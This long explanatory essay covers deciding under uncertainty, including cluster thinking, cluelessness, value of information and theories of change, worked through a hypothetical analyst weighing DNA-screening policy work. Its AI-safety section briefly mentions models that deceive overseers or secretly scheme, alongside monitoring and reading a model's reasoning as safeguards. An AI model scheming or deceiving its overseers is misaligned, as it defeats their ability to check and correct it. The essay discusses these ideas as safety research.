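Shrinkage still relies on a single calculation. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky contrasts two ways of making decisions. In sequence thinking, people break a decision into questions, make a best guess at each, and accept the conclusion those guesses lead to. In cluster thinking, they consider the decision from several perspectives, such as a cost-effectiveness estimate, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limit the weight given to any uncertain perspective.

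His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the value of each, then cuts the space charity's estimate by 95% for speculative calculations, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts prefer vaccination and 95% for the weaker record of such charities. Together these cuts divide the estimate by 8,000, but the space charity can still win if its original estimate was large enough. A cluster thinker counts the space charity's lead as one weak point in its favour, and chooses vaccination because the more reliable considerations support it.

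The best argument for cluster thinking is that one bad estimate can ruin a conclusion that depends on many. Karnofsky cites an argument for having one's body frozen after death that depends on ten propositions, each given a probability of 50 to 80%. If the probability of one were actually one in 100,000, the estimate of their combined probability would be at least 50,000 times too high. He also points out that successful forecasters usually combine several models and distrust any model whose answers differ wildly from the rest.

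However, cluster thinking can give the claim that one cause is 100,000 times better than another no more weight than the claim that it is ten times better, which is strange. Cluster thinkers also struggle to explain how they weighed their perspectives, so they are hard for others to correct. The perspectives may not be independent, since five experts who all relied on the same report add little to it. And somebody who defers to conventional opinion will reject most good new ideas. Karnofsky admits that he was slow to accept the case for working on global catastrophic risks because he underestimated how much research supported it. He uses sequence thinking to generate and examine ideas and cluster thinking for most final choices, which seems sensible for anyone whose calculations are as rough as Mara's.

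### Spreading effort across worldviews

Some disagreements concern values as well as facts. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. At the time, GiveWell estimated that $100 given to its top charity saved about one year of human life, and Open Philanthropy's figures for campaigns against battery cages implied a cost of about one cent per year of a hen's life. If a year for a hen matters as much as a year for a person, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the charity. If it matters a hundredth as much, they do 100 times as much good, and if hens don't matter, the campaigns do no good.

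A funder who wants to maximise expected value might put all their money into the worldview that looks best. Unlike an investor, who could go bankrupt, a funder has no special reason to fear a total failure. If a cause would be 10,000 times better than the others under one worldview, even a 1% chance that the worldview is right seems enough to justify funding only that cause.

Karnofsky's case for spreading the money relies on diminishing returns. He considers ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others, and supposes that ten times the funding for a cause achieves only twice as much. If a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview, dividing the budget equally achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units, while putting it all into the best worldview achieves 5 × 2 = 10. The best worldview would have to be more than nine times as good as each of the others for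 concentrating the budget to achieve more.

Karnofsky also thinks that if people with different values bargained before they knew who would be rich, they would agree that whoever became rich should fund the others' causes up to the point of diminishing returns. And a funder with staff in several fields can change direction more easily if it changes its mind.

Karnofsky acknowledges that spreading the money works only if the worldviews have roughly similar expected value. He thinks they do, once he allows for his doubts about how to model expected value. But his own comparison of hens and people gives values that differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands, so the case for spreading the money depends heavily on whether those doubts justify treating such values as roughly equal.

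The argument also applies much better to a foundation than to an individual. One person's work rarely pushes a field into diminishing returns, and Mara would probably achieve less by splitting her week among three careers than by focusing on one.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

According to Karnofsky, some people would focus on the far future even if there were more than a 99% chance that the arguments for doing so were misguided, because the value would be so great if the arguments were right. He objects that such people have left themselves no realistic way to change their minds. They could also be exploited by a stranger who asks for $10 and promises to save 10<sup>20</sup> lives in return. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth is worth 100 million lives in expectation, and he can raise that number by promising more.

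The shrinkage formula partly solves this problem, because claims of enormous value are usually very uncertain. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error in any claim is as large as the claim. A claim of 10 then shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so larger promises lower the estimated value of the stranger's offer. But this result assumes that true values follow a normal distribution, in which projects a thousand times better than usual practically never exist. If a few such projects exist, very large claims deserve more weight than the formula gives them.

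Defenders of expected value reply that ignoring small probabilities has absurd results too. Suppose someone always accepts a 1% cut in their chance of success (from 50% to 49.5%, say) in exchange for a prize ten times as large. Each trade looks reasonable, but after a thousand of them the chance is less than one ten-thousandth of what it was. To avoid ending up with such a small chance, they have to refuse one of the trades, and it is hard to say why that trade is worse than the one before.

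A rule against small probabilities would also forbid a lot of sensible work. In the first section's example, a thousand people together cut a risk from 10% to 9%, an average of 10 ppm each. If they all ignored effects below 0.1%, none of them would do the work. Their 10 ppm is each person's average share of a reduction that the group could reasonably expect to achieve, whereas the stranger's one in a trillion is a guess about whether his story is true. People who work on catastrophic risks can accept the first kind of small probability and remain very suspicious of the second.

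### Effects that nobody can foresee

It may be unclear whether a project would do good at all, as well as how much good it would do. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, James Lenman (2000) imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman and so makes Hitler's birth possible many generations later. Almost anything people do changes who is born later, so the foreseeable effects of an action may be a tiny part of its total effects. Lenman presents this as an objection to judging actions by their consequences.

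Hilary Greaves answers part of the objection in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. The bandit had no more reason to expect the woman's descendants to include a tyrant than a great benefactor. When reasons are symmetrical like this, the unknown effects cancel in expectation, and people can decide based on the effects they can foresee. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

She thinks complex cluelessness is more serious. It arises when people have reasons to expect important effects in both directions and don't know how to weigh them. For example, saving children's lives may change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Mara's screening law might stop an attacker, but it might also drive some customers to suppliers who check nothing, or draw attention to the gaps that remain. These possible effects don't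 cancel out just because Mara can't measure them.

One response is that the effects of most actions eventually fade, so only the next few decades or centuries need to count. Christian Tarsney tests this idea in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* by comparing spending money to prevent extinction with spending it to help people now. Later events may erase the difference made by preventing extinction. Humanity might die out anyway, or another intelligent species might have taken its place if it had died out. If such events occur at a constant rate *r*, the probability that the difference still exists after time *t* is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. At a rate of 1% per century, this probability falls to one half after about 6,900 years.

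The total expected value then depends on how civilisation grows. If it stays the same size, the total is proportional to 1/*r*. If it spreads through space at a constant speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, and the total is roughly proportional to 1/*r*<sup>4</sup>. Suppose *r* has a 99% chance of being 10% per century and a 1% chance of being 0.1%. That 1% chance supplies about half of the expected value without expansion, and practically all of it with expansion.

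Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the long run looks robust for people who maximise expected value and are willing to rely on tiny probabilities. On some common views about the future, though, the case depends heavily on those probabilities. His model doesn't address complex cluelessness, because it assumes that the intervention changes the world for the better and estimates only how long the change lasts.

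Anthony DiGiovanni has pressed the problem of direction further. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he argues that people have never thought of many of the futures that matter, and so cannot assign them probabilities in the usual way. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

- To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, people need some reason to expect that a perfectly informed reasoner's calculation would favour it.
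- If they understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no such reason.
- They do understand the total consequences of their actions that coarsely, because those consequences may include the aftermath of superintelligent AI or the settlement of space.

DiGiovanni thinks any single expected value would be arbitrary here, so he uses a range of values, one for each reasonable way of filling in the missing details. One action is better than another only if it is better under every reasonable way of filling them in. This can be true even when the ranges overlap. Suppose option A is worth between 4 and 8 and option B between 3 and 7. If A is worth 1 more than B however the details are filled in, A is better. But if some reasonable assumptions favour A and others favour B, neither is better, nor are they equal, and impartial concern for the total consequences gives no guidance.

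William MacAskill and Nate Soares reply that people don't know which way the unknown consequences point, so these should cancel in expectation. DiGiovanni answers that discovering one new consequence changes what people should expect of the others, so the unknown consequences are not perfectly symmetric. Another reply is that human judgement is probably a little better than chance, and that even a slight advantage is enough to prefer one action. DiGiovanni says there is no direct evidence that people beat chance when judging total consequences, and that they may systematically notice some kinds of consequence more than others. Ngo points out that people also have coarse models and blind spots in everyday decisions, where nobody thinks they are clueless. DiGiovanni responds that everyday comparisons don't depend on arbitrary details in the same way. That seems right for buying a car, but for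 a large range of decisions, including most public policy, it is hard to say whether the comparison depends on such details.

*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, a 2026 reply, recommends beginning with the reasons for and against particular actions rather than their effect on global welfare. It was one of 76 entries in an essay competition on cluelessness, which is still an open question. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that Elliott Thornley won first prize and that the judges, who included DiGiovanni, withheld a further prize of up to $50,000.

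The practical consequences depend on which premise people reject. DiGiovanni says that people who think it acceptable to ignore effects they are clueless about should arguably favour work with nearer benefits, while those who trust their best guesses should include as many remote considerations as they can. He also accepts that people can compare actions on a limited scale if they understand the mechanisms well and have succeeded consistently in similar cases. Mara cares mainly about people alive now, so most of the argument doesn't apply to her. But she has something like that record of success only in forecasting seasonal influenza, and nobody has it in preventing deliberate pandemics, so she should be less sure of her estimates for the screening law.

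### Finding what would reverse the ranking

To test her ranking, Mara begins by giving each important input a range as well as an average. She leaves option C aside until she has thought about timing. She thinks that five years of her work on option A would reduce the risk by 5 ppm, as much as the $1 million campaign in the previous section. For option B, she thinks there is a 30% chance that officials would act on her forecasts, and that acting on them would remove 0.05% of a 2% risk from all pandemics, half of it from natural pandemics and half from engineered ones. That gives an expected reduction of 3 ppm.

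She is 90% sure of each range in the table. The last column shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, for B to overtake A.

| Input | Average | Range | B overtakes A if it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What she adds to the chance of a law | 1 point | 0.1 to 3 points | below 0.6 points |
| Share of engineered risk the law removes | 5% | 1% to 15% | below 3% |
| Risk of an engineered pandemic | 1% | 0.2% to 3% | below 0.43% |
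| Chance that officials act on forecasts | 30% | 5% to 60% | above 50% |

Multiplying the three lowest figures for option A gives 0.02 ppm, and the three highest give 135 ppm. Both are too extreme, because three unrelated guesses will rarely all be that far off in the same direction. If the inputs are independent and log-normal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the 90% range for A is roughly 0.13 to 21 ppm. A lead of 5 to 3 means little with a range that wide, and even a modest correction for the optimizer's curse could reverse it.

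Any of the four inputs could reverse the ranking while staying within its range. The estimated risk of an engineered pandemic would need the largest proportional drop, because it counts towards both options, and Mara is unlikely to be able to narrow that estimate. She has a better chance of narrowing her estimate of how much she would raise the chance of a law, because the people running the campaign know whether they lack somebody with her skills.

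To estimate what the answer is worth, she simplifies by supposing a 50% chance that the campaign lacks such a person, making option A worth 10 ppm, and a 50% chance that it already has one, making A worth nothing. Option B is worth 3 ppm either way. If she has to choose now, she picks A and expects 5 ppm. If she could learn the truth first, she would pick A half the time and B half the time, and expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 ppm. Perfect information is therefore worth 1.5 ppm. A month spent asking would use up about a sixtieth of a five-year plan and so lose about 0.08 ppm.

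Interviews won't give her perfect information, so suppose they point to the right answer 80% of the time. After an encouraging answer, A is worth 8 ppm and she picks it. After a discouraging one, A is worth 2 ppm and she switches to B, which is worth 3 ppm. She expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5 ppm, so the interviews add 0.5 ppm, still about six times what she loses by spending a month on them. But if they were right 70% of the time or less, A would be worth at least 3 ppm even after a discouraging answer, so she would have no reason to switch and the month would be wasted.

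## Writing a theory of change and putting probabilities on its steps

Mara's estimate of 5 ppm for option A relies on guesses about how much she would raise the chance of a law and how much risk the law would remove. Both amounts depend on what many other people do. To write a theory of change, she lists those people and what each would have to do differently, so that she can question the guesses one at a time.

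### Where the method comes from

The method comes from the evaluation of social programmes. In the early 1990s, American foundations were paying for neighbourhood programmes that tried to improve schools, housing, health and jobs all at once. Evaluators could rarely find a similar neighbourhood to compare with, and the results might take a decade. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, a chapter in a 1995 Aspen Institute book, the Harvard evaluation researcher Carol Weiss argued that the people running a programme should spell out how they expected their activities to lead, step by step, to the results they wanted. Evaluators could then check the early steps without waiting for the final results.

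A list of activities doesn't allow this. In one of Weiss's examples, teachers visit pupils' homes to help them do better at school. The visits might work because the teachers learn about the children's lives and teach them differently, or because the parents learn what the school expects and start helping with homework. An evaluator would check whether lessons had changed in the first case, and whether parents were helping with homework in the second. If marks don't improve, the theory also helps to explain why. The teachers may have made too few visits, or they may have made plenty without changing anything.

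In a 1998 paper for the Aspen Institute, James Connell and Anne Kubisch said that a good theory of change should be plausible, doable and testable. People who work on rare catastrophes can't test the final link, but they can test many of the earlier ones. Mara could find out, for instance, whether a supplier fills a disguised test order.

### Working backward and forward

Mara wants to prevent anyone planning a deliberate pandemic from getting the DNA. She starts with that outcome and works backward, asking at each point what would have to be true just before. Suppliers would have to refuse dangerous orders. Gammack, drawing on his experience as an industry executive, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that some won't do so voluntarily, because screening costs money and a supplier that skips it may win the order. So a law would have to compel them, a legislator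 would have to sponsor it, and somebody would have to write a workable text.

Next she works forward from what she can do. She can analyse data, estimate how often a screening rule would flag harmless orders, and explain the results in writing. The two chains don't quite meet, because a good technical memo has no effect unless a legislator's staff read it. She therefore needs an introduction to the staff, or a job with an organisation they already trust. People who only work forward tend to miss such gaps because every activity on their list looks useful, while working only backward can produce a plan that nobody available can start.

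For each step, she then writes down who must act differently, what she is assuming, and what observation would show she was wrong. Some of these observations can later serve as milestones. The probabilities are invented, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

| Step | Who must act differently | Assumption | What would refute it | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
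| The draft is sound | Mara and her co-authors | A rule can catch dangerous orders without blocking ordinary research | In trials, suppliers delay many harmless orders or miss dangerous ones | 0.8 |
| A sponsor adopts it | A legislator and staff | They want technical help | They have a text and won't change it | 0.5 |
| It becomes law | Both chambers and the president | Nobody powerful objects strongly enough to stop it | The bill never leaves committee | 0.4 |
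| Firms comply | DNA suppliers | Breaking the rule costs more than screening | Suppliers fill disguised test orders | 0.5 |
| It covers the routes that matter | Would-be attackers | They have no easy alternative source | Testers get the same material from sources outside the law | 0.5 |

### Calculating Mara's impact

The chance that every step succeeds is the product of the probabilities:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.04

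Mara can't take credit for all of that 4%, because somebody else might persuade a sponsor. She thinks that without her, a sponsor would adopt an equally sound draft with probability 0.375, and the other steps would be just as likely. The chance of success without her is then 3%, so she adds one percentage point. If full success would remove 100 ppm of risk, her counterfactual impact is 0.01 × 100 ppm, or 1 ppm.

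The new estimate is a fifth of her earlier one. She now thinks her help would raise the law's chance of passing from 12% to 16%, a gain of four percentage points where she had guessed one. But she had assumed that the law would remove 500 ppm if it passed, and she now thinks it would have only a one-in-four chance of working as intended and would remove only 100 ppm if it did. Option B, at 3 ppm, is therefore ahead, but it would be unfair to choose it on that basis because she hasn't yet examined its steps in the same detail, and its estimate might fall too.

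Her work on the sponsor step raises the overall chance of success by a third, from 0.03 to 0.04. To do as much good on another step, she would have to raise its probability by a third too, taking passage from 0.4 to 0.53, or either compliance or adequate coverage from 0.5 to 0.67. She couldn't do it by improving the draft, because even a perfect draft would raise that step's probability by only a quarter.

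Passage is the least likely step, so a gain of ten percentage points would help most there. But the campaign for a law is already crowded, and Mara would probably add very little to it. Compliance and coverage look more promising for her. Both depend on technical questions, such as how to test a screening system and which short sequences to include. She should work on whichever step she could raise by the largest proportion in the time she has, even if another step is less likely.

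### Comparing the plan with events in 2026

Both chambers already have bills. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, Senator Cotton introduced the Senate bill on 29 January 2026, and it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen orders and customers. If Mara counts these texts as sound, her first two steps are already done, and their probabilities become 1 whether or not she takes part. The chance of full success rises to 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.1, but her impact falls to zero, because all of it came from finding a sponsor.

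She may still get a small chance to influence the legislation. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills and aims for enactment early in the next Congress. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so if neither passes by January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce a text and could improve it.

The compliance step has changed too. Under the previous government's 2024 framework, suppliers only had to declare that they screened orders, and independent testers later found that some screened badly. The November 2026 policy requires the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to verify screening systems and test suppliers. Suppliers must report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and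 remain ineligible for up to five years, and a single violation can count against their whole institution.

These are strong incentives for anyone with federal money. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, cites estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA are federally funded. Suppliers may find it simpler to screen everyone than to sort their customers, but they are not required to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to start screening.

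Mara's last assumption looks the weakest. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, reports several American scientists' doubts about the new policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that an attacker could use several suppliers to order fragments too short for the policy to cover, then join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines and only within the United States, and that people can alter a pathogen's DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work.

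Foreign suppliers are a large part of the problem. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy that Sentinel Bio's staff wrote for the Washington think tank, estimates that about 200 companies sell gene-length DNA. Only a quarter of them are in the United States, and 11% are in the EU. An American rule can still affect some foreign suppliers because they want American customers. The strategy reports that a German supplier bought a better screening tool because its customers needed a screened source to qualify for American research grants. Hopkins suggests that access to the American market could spread screening more effectively than diplomacy.

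Gammack writes that one supplier's failure can undermine everyone else's work. IFP disagrees, arguing that if attackers can't tell which suppliers screen, they risk an investigation each time they order. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did.

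The strategy's authors also modelled an attacker who picks a supplier, may fail, and may try again. A simplified version shows how partial coverage works. Let *s* be the chance that screening stops an order, and *q* the chance that the attacker is arrested or gives up after being stopped. The chance *A* that the attacker eventually gets the material satisfies *A* = (1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *q*)*A*, so

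*A* = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *s*(1 − *q*))

Suppose that screening catches 90% of dangerous orders wherever suppliers use it, and that *q* is 50% (both figures are invented). Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% cuts the attacker's chance of success from 95% to 90%. Raising it from 80% to 90% cuts that chance from 44% to 32%, more than twice the reduction. In the fuller model, patchy screening also had almost no benefit, and results improved rapidly once coverage passed 50 to 60%.

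None of this helps if attackers can identify the suppliers that don't screen, because they will order from those. The strategy was written by funders of screening work who share their model only on request, so outsiders can't easily check how realistic its inputs are. But Mara can still learn from the model that "firms comply" is too vague. In the simplified version, if half the suppliers comply, the attacker still succeeds 71% of the time, and the benefit is only about a third of what full compliance would bring. She should say what share of suppliers has to comply and how likely that is.

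### Common errors

Steps are easy to leave out. Mara's chain has no steps for writing the detailed rules, funding the agency that tests suppliers, or keeping the law in force. The 2024 framework shows why the last one matters. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the framework's first stage was due to take effect on 26 April 2025, and its second, which lowered the screening threshold from 200 nucleotides to 50, on 13 October 2026. Nine days after the first date, a new president ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, which took them 18 months. If Mara added two steps with a probability of 0.8 each, her 1 ppm would fall to 0.64 ppm.

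Adding steps can also make almost any outcome look unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had listed six stages that Trump had to get through and given him about a 50% chance at each. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people list many stages, underestimate the probability of each, and overlook ways of succeeding that skip some of them.

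One reason the probabilities come out too low is that people forget to update them after each success. Suppose a plan has three steps, and politicians are equally likely to be worried or indifferent about the problem. Each step has an 80% chance of success if they are worried and 20% if they are indifferent. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives a 12.5% chance of completing all three. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.8<sup>3</sup> + 0.5 × 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 26%, because success at the first step is evidence that politicians are worried. The second step then becomes 68% likely, and the third about 76% if the second also succeeds. Success at one step can also make another less likely. For instance, a law that covers more routes might win fewer votes, in which case multiplying the averages gives an answer that is too high.

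Ignoring other paths distorts a person's own impact as well as the chance of success. Other people might secure the DNA supply through the federal policy, a Californian bill or foreign laws. If there were an independent 50% chance that they would achieve everything Mara wants without her bill, success would become much more likely and her impact would halve to 0.5 ppm. On the other hand, her own work might help in more than one way, since officials elsewhere could reuse a good draft. (The next section compares plans with few paths and plans with many.)

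Finally, some steps may do harm. A public list of suppliers that screen would reward responsible firms, but it would also tell attackers which suppliers to avoid. Mara's calculation assigns zero value to a law that passes but fails, yet such a law might persuade officials that they had solved the problem. Her work raises the chance of a law that works from 3% to 4%, and the chance of one that passes but fails from 9% to 12%. Because the second increase is three times the first, her work would increase the risk overall if a failed law did more than a third as much harm as a successful one did good.

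### Two examples from AI safety

In March 2022 Neel Nanda, who later led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. It collects about twenty reasons why interpretability, the study of how an AI model's internal workings produce its behaviour, might reduce the risk from AI. For example, interpretability might help researchers catch a model that was deceiving them, give regulators something definite to require of companies, or let people learn what a model knows without letting it act in the world.

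Such a list shows how many different outcomes people have in mind when they call a field useful, but each entry still needs its own chain of steps. For detecting deception to prevent a disaster, researchers would need a method that works on the most capable models, a company would have to use it before release, and managers would have to hold back a model that failed. Better interpretability research helps mainly with the first step. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through many of Nanda's entries and argued that most were weak or that other methods would serve better.

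Evidence has since emerged against some of the technical assumptions. In March 2025, Nanda's team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. Detectors built with them were worse than simpler ones at recognising harmful requests, and the team gave the tool lower priority. In May, Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that no current approach was likely to detect deception with high reliability, though interpretability could still be one safeguard among several. In December, his team described moving from trying to understand models completely to working on problems where it could measure progress. A theory of change should make such revisions possible, as the team found that a step was weaker than it had hoped and changed its work while still pursuing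 the same outcome.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, worked backward from minimum requirements to the measures needed to meet them. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), he asked what AI companies should do if AI could take over the work of AI researchers as early as 2027. His two requirements were that companies prevent the theft of their most capable models, and that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research not be scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims of its own. He assumed no major breakthroughs in safety research, and proposed measures such as better security, closer monitoring, and keeping models' written reasoning readable and honest.

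Hobbhahn presented this as a rough plan and invited others to improve it, partly because he had seen so few detailed plans in public. His assumption about written reasoning is worth watching. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues from many AI companies and institutes argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading models' reasoning was a promising safeguard, but that changes in training could easily destroy it.

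Other writers that January disagreed about who would carry out such a plan. Joshua Clymer, in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, imagined a responsible company that could aim to hand safety research over to trustworthy AI systems or to help bring about a long, coordinated pause. Buck Shlegeris, in *Ten people on the inside*, considered a company whose leaders cared much less, where perhaps ten worried employees would have little computing power or cooperation. Those ten people could not carry out many of the measures that suit Clymer's company, so anyone using Hobbhahn's list should decide which kind of company they expect before choosing what to work on.

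### Playing to your outs

In a 2022 post, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish advised people who are pessimistic about AI to think like card players who are losing. A player's "outs" are the cards that could still win them the game. A player who will lose unless the next card is an ace should play as if it will be an ace, because nothing they do matters otherwise. Ladish was responding to Yudkowsky, who had written that humanity was very unlikely to survive and that people should aim to improve its odds even if the odds remained terrible.

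A person can soundly ignore the cases in which every available plan would be equally useless. If Mara is choosing between two ways of improving a bill, she can ignore the chance that Congress passes nothing, because both improvements would then be worthless. She has to consider that chance when comparing work on the bill with designing tests for NIST, because the tests could be useful under the federal policy even if no bill passes.

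Yudkowsky warned in the same 2022 post that people who plan around one convenient assumption usually go on to make several more, each less likely than they think, until they are planning for a world very different from the real one. If Mara assumes that Congress will pass a law, that NIST will get its money and that attackers won't use short fragments, and each is independently 50% likely, all three will hold in only one case in eight. A plan that removed 16 ppm in that case and nothing otherwise would remove 2 ppm on average, less than a plan that reliably removed 3 ppm. She can avoid this mistake by keeping the probability of every assumption in the calculation, including the ones she has decided to act on.

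Card players also know which cards are left in the deck, whereas people trying to prevent a catastrophe have to guess. Someone who is sure that only one desperate plan can succeed may take risks that would be reckless if that belief were wrong, such as pushing through a law that exposes its own gaps. Before committing to that plan, they should ask people who disagree with them whether the other plans are hopeless.

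## Choosing between narrow and broad routes to impact

Mara's estimate for option A fell from 5 ppm to 1 ppm once she wrote out its steps. She still has to examine option B as closely, and B is a different kind of plan. A screening law would prevent a pandemic in one way, by keeping DNA from an attacker, while a good forecasting team could help in many ways, including some she can't yet describe.

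Beckstead drew a similar distinction in his 2013 thesis. Targeted attempts to shape the far future aim at a specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting Earth. Broad attempts, such as improving education for talented young people, rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee. He put teaching children to be good stewards of the future in between. He thought nobody knew where on this spectrum the best opportunities lay. People who care about the far future but judge good works by ordinary standards are therefore betting that the ripple effects of everyday good works will do more than the best targeted attempts.

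### Steps and paths

Beckstead's examples differ in two ways at once. In 2015 Robert Wiblin, later director of research at 80,000 Hours, pointed out that people meant several different things by "broad" and "narrow". Cotton-Barratt replied that he used separate words for two of these meanings. He classed plans as direct or indirect by how many causal steps they involve, and as narrow or broad by how many causal paths lead from them to the result. The table gives one example of each combination.

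| | Few paths (narrow) | Many paths (broad) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Few steps (direct)** | Handing out bed nets | Storing food for any disaster that ruins harvests |
| **Many steps (indirect)** | Getting a DNA-screening law passed | Promoting peace |

The bed net and peace work examples come from *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can. A bed net protects a family from mosquitoes once somebody distributes it and the family hangs it up. Peace could reduce existential risk in countless ways, each through a long sequence of events. A food store could keep people alive after a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or a crop disease, and in each case somebody only has to hand out the food. Mara's screening law leads to one result, and five steps must succeed to reach it.

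It is hard to say what counts as a step. Wiblin suggested ignoring anything at least 99% likely to happen, but admitted that the number of steps still depends on how much people lump together. Mara could make option A look shorter by merging "a sponsor adopts it" with "it becomes law", but this would not make the plan more direct.

Cotton-Barratt is most suspicious of plans that are both indirect and narrow, because a mistake about any step can eliminate all of their impact. If each step has a 10% chance of resting on a fatal mistake, a plan with two steps has a 19% chance of failing, and a plan with five steps has a 41% chance. A broad plan with twenty separate five-step paths would also lose 41% of its value on average, but it would almost never lose everything, because one mistake would ruin only one path.

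He also thinks that people should demand stronger evidence for direct, narrow work, because such evidence is easier to get. For example, a charity can run a trial to test bed nets but not to test efforts toward world peace. This is reasonable, but people with weak plans could use it to avoid hard questions by calling their plans broad.

### Altruists in 1500 and 1800

Several writers have defended broad work by imagining an altruist in the past. In Beckstead's version, somebody in 1500 reads a novel that features telephones and decides to help future people communicate quickly over long distances. Designing telephones would be pointless, because this person knows almost nothing about how they might work. Beckstead thinks it would make more sense to become a teacher, or to fight political and religious threats to science, and so help later generations invent the telephone themselves.

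Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, imagines an altruist in 1800 who knows nothing of most modern economics, physics, biology or psychology. If this person had bet on which specific issue would matter most centuries later, they would almost certainly have been wrong. But they might have guessed correctly that world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit all sides would be important. Tomasik concludes that these may still be among the best things to promote today. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made a similar point in 1973 when he asked whether Jeremy Bentham or Karl Marx could have foreseen the atom bomb.

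The essayist Gwern Branwen describes somebody in England in 1500 who decides that preventing the end of humanity is the most important task, and so devotes his life to researching the Devil and the Apocalypse. He would have done more good by working, investing or making scientific discoveries, since growth and science eventually led to vaccines, rockets and enough wealth to pay for reducing risks. *Optimal existential risk reduction investment* (Branwen, 2014) offers a model in which the best strategy may be to gradually spend more on reducing existential risk as people get richer.

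These stories show that people are bad at guessing which specific problems will matter centuries later. They are less convincing as a case for any particular kind of broad work, because Branwen and Tomasik disagree about what it should be. Branwen recommends economic growth and scientific discovery. Tomasik deliberately leaves growth and technology off his list because he thinks they might speed up dangers more than safeguards. Both writers know how the last two centuries turned out and still disagree, so an altruist in 1800 would have found the choice even harder.

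The stories also leave out narrow work that succeeded. Edward Jenner published his findings on smallpox vaccination in 1798, so an altruist in 1800 could have spent their life vaccinating people. That would have been about as narrow as handing out bed nets and would have contributed to the eradication of smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared in 1980. The altruist wouldn't have needed to predict anything about the twentieth century, because smallpox was already killing people and the vaccine already worked.

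Beckstead told his story for a more limited purpose. He was discussing people who hope for infinitely good outcomes, and arguing that they should probably leave the search for such outcomes to their descendants. He says the comparison with the telephone depends on three conditions:

- Future people will want the thing if it is possible at all.
- They will be vastly better than we are at getting it.
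- We have no very effective way of working on it directly.

Preventing extinction meets only the first of these. Future people can't prevent a catastrophe that has already killed everyone, and suppliers can screen DNA orders now. In the same thesis, Beckstead says reducing existential risk may be the most attractive way to shape the far future, partly because it works even if people know very little about that future.

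He thought broad work was more promising for smaller lasting changes, such as slightly better values or political systems. Nobody could have predicted the effects of Jesus's life, for example. The men who wrote the US Constitution knew their decisions might last, but even they would have found it hard to say in advance which measures would turn out best. This unpredictability makes it harder to improve the future in the ways Forethought recommends.

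### Ord's two replies

According to the EA Forum, Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that comparisons with earlier centuries may be misleading, because most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. Narrow work on those technologies should therefore achieve far more than narrow work on existential risk could have in 1500.

This is a good answer to Branwen. The historian Tom Moynihan says on the 80,000 Hours podcast that until the eighteenth century almost nobody could imagine a natural event ending humanity or life. Branwen's researcher was studying the Apocalypse before people had even the idea of natural extinction, let alone a list of its likely causes. Mara, by contrast, can name a danger, the laboratory methods that create it and the firms that sell the materials.

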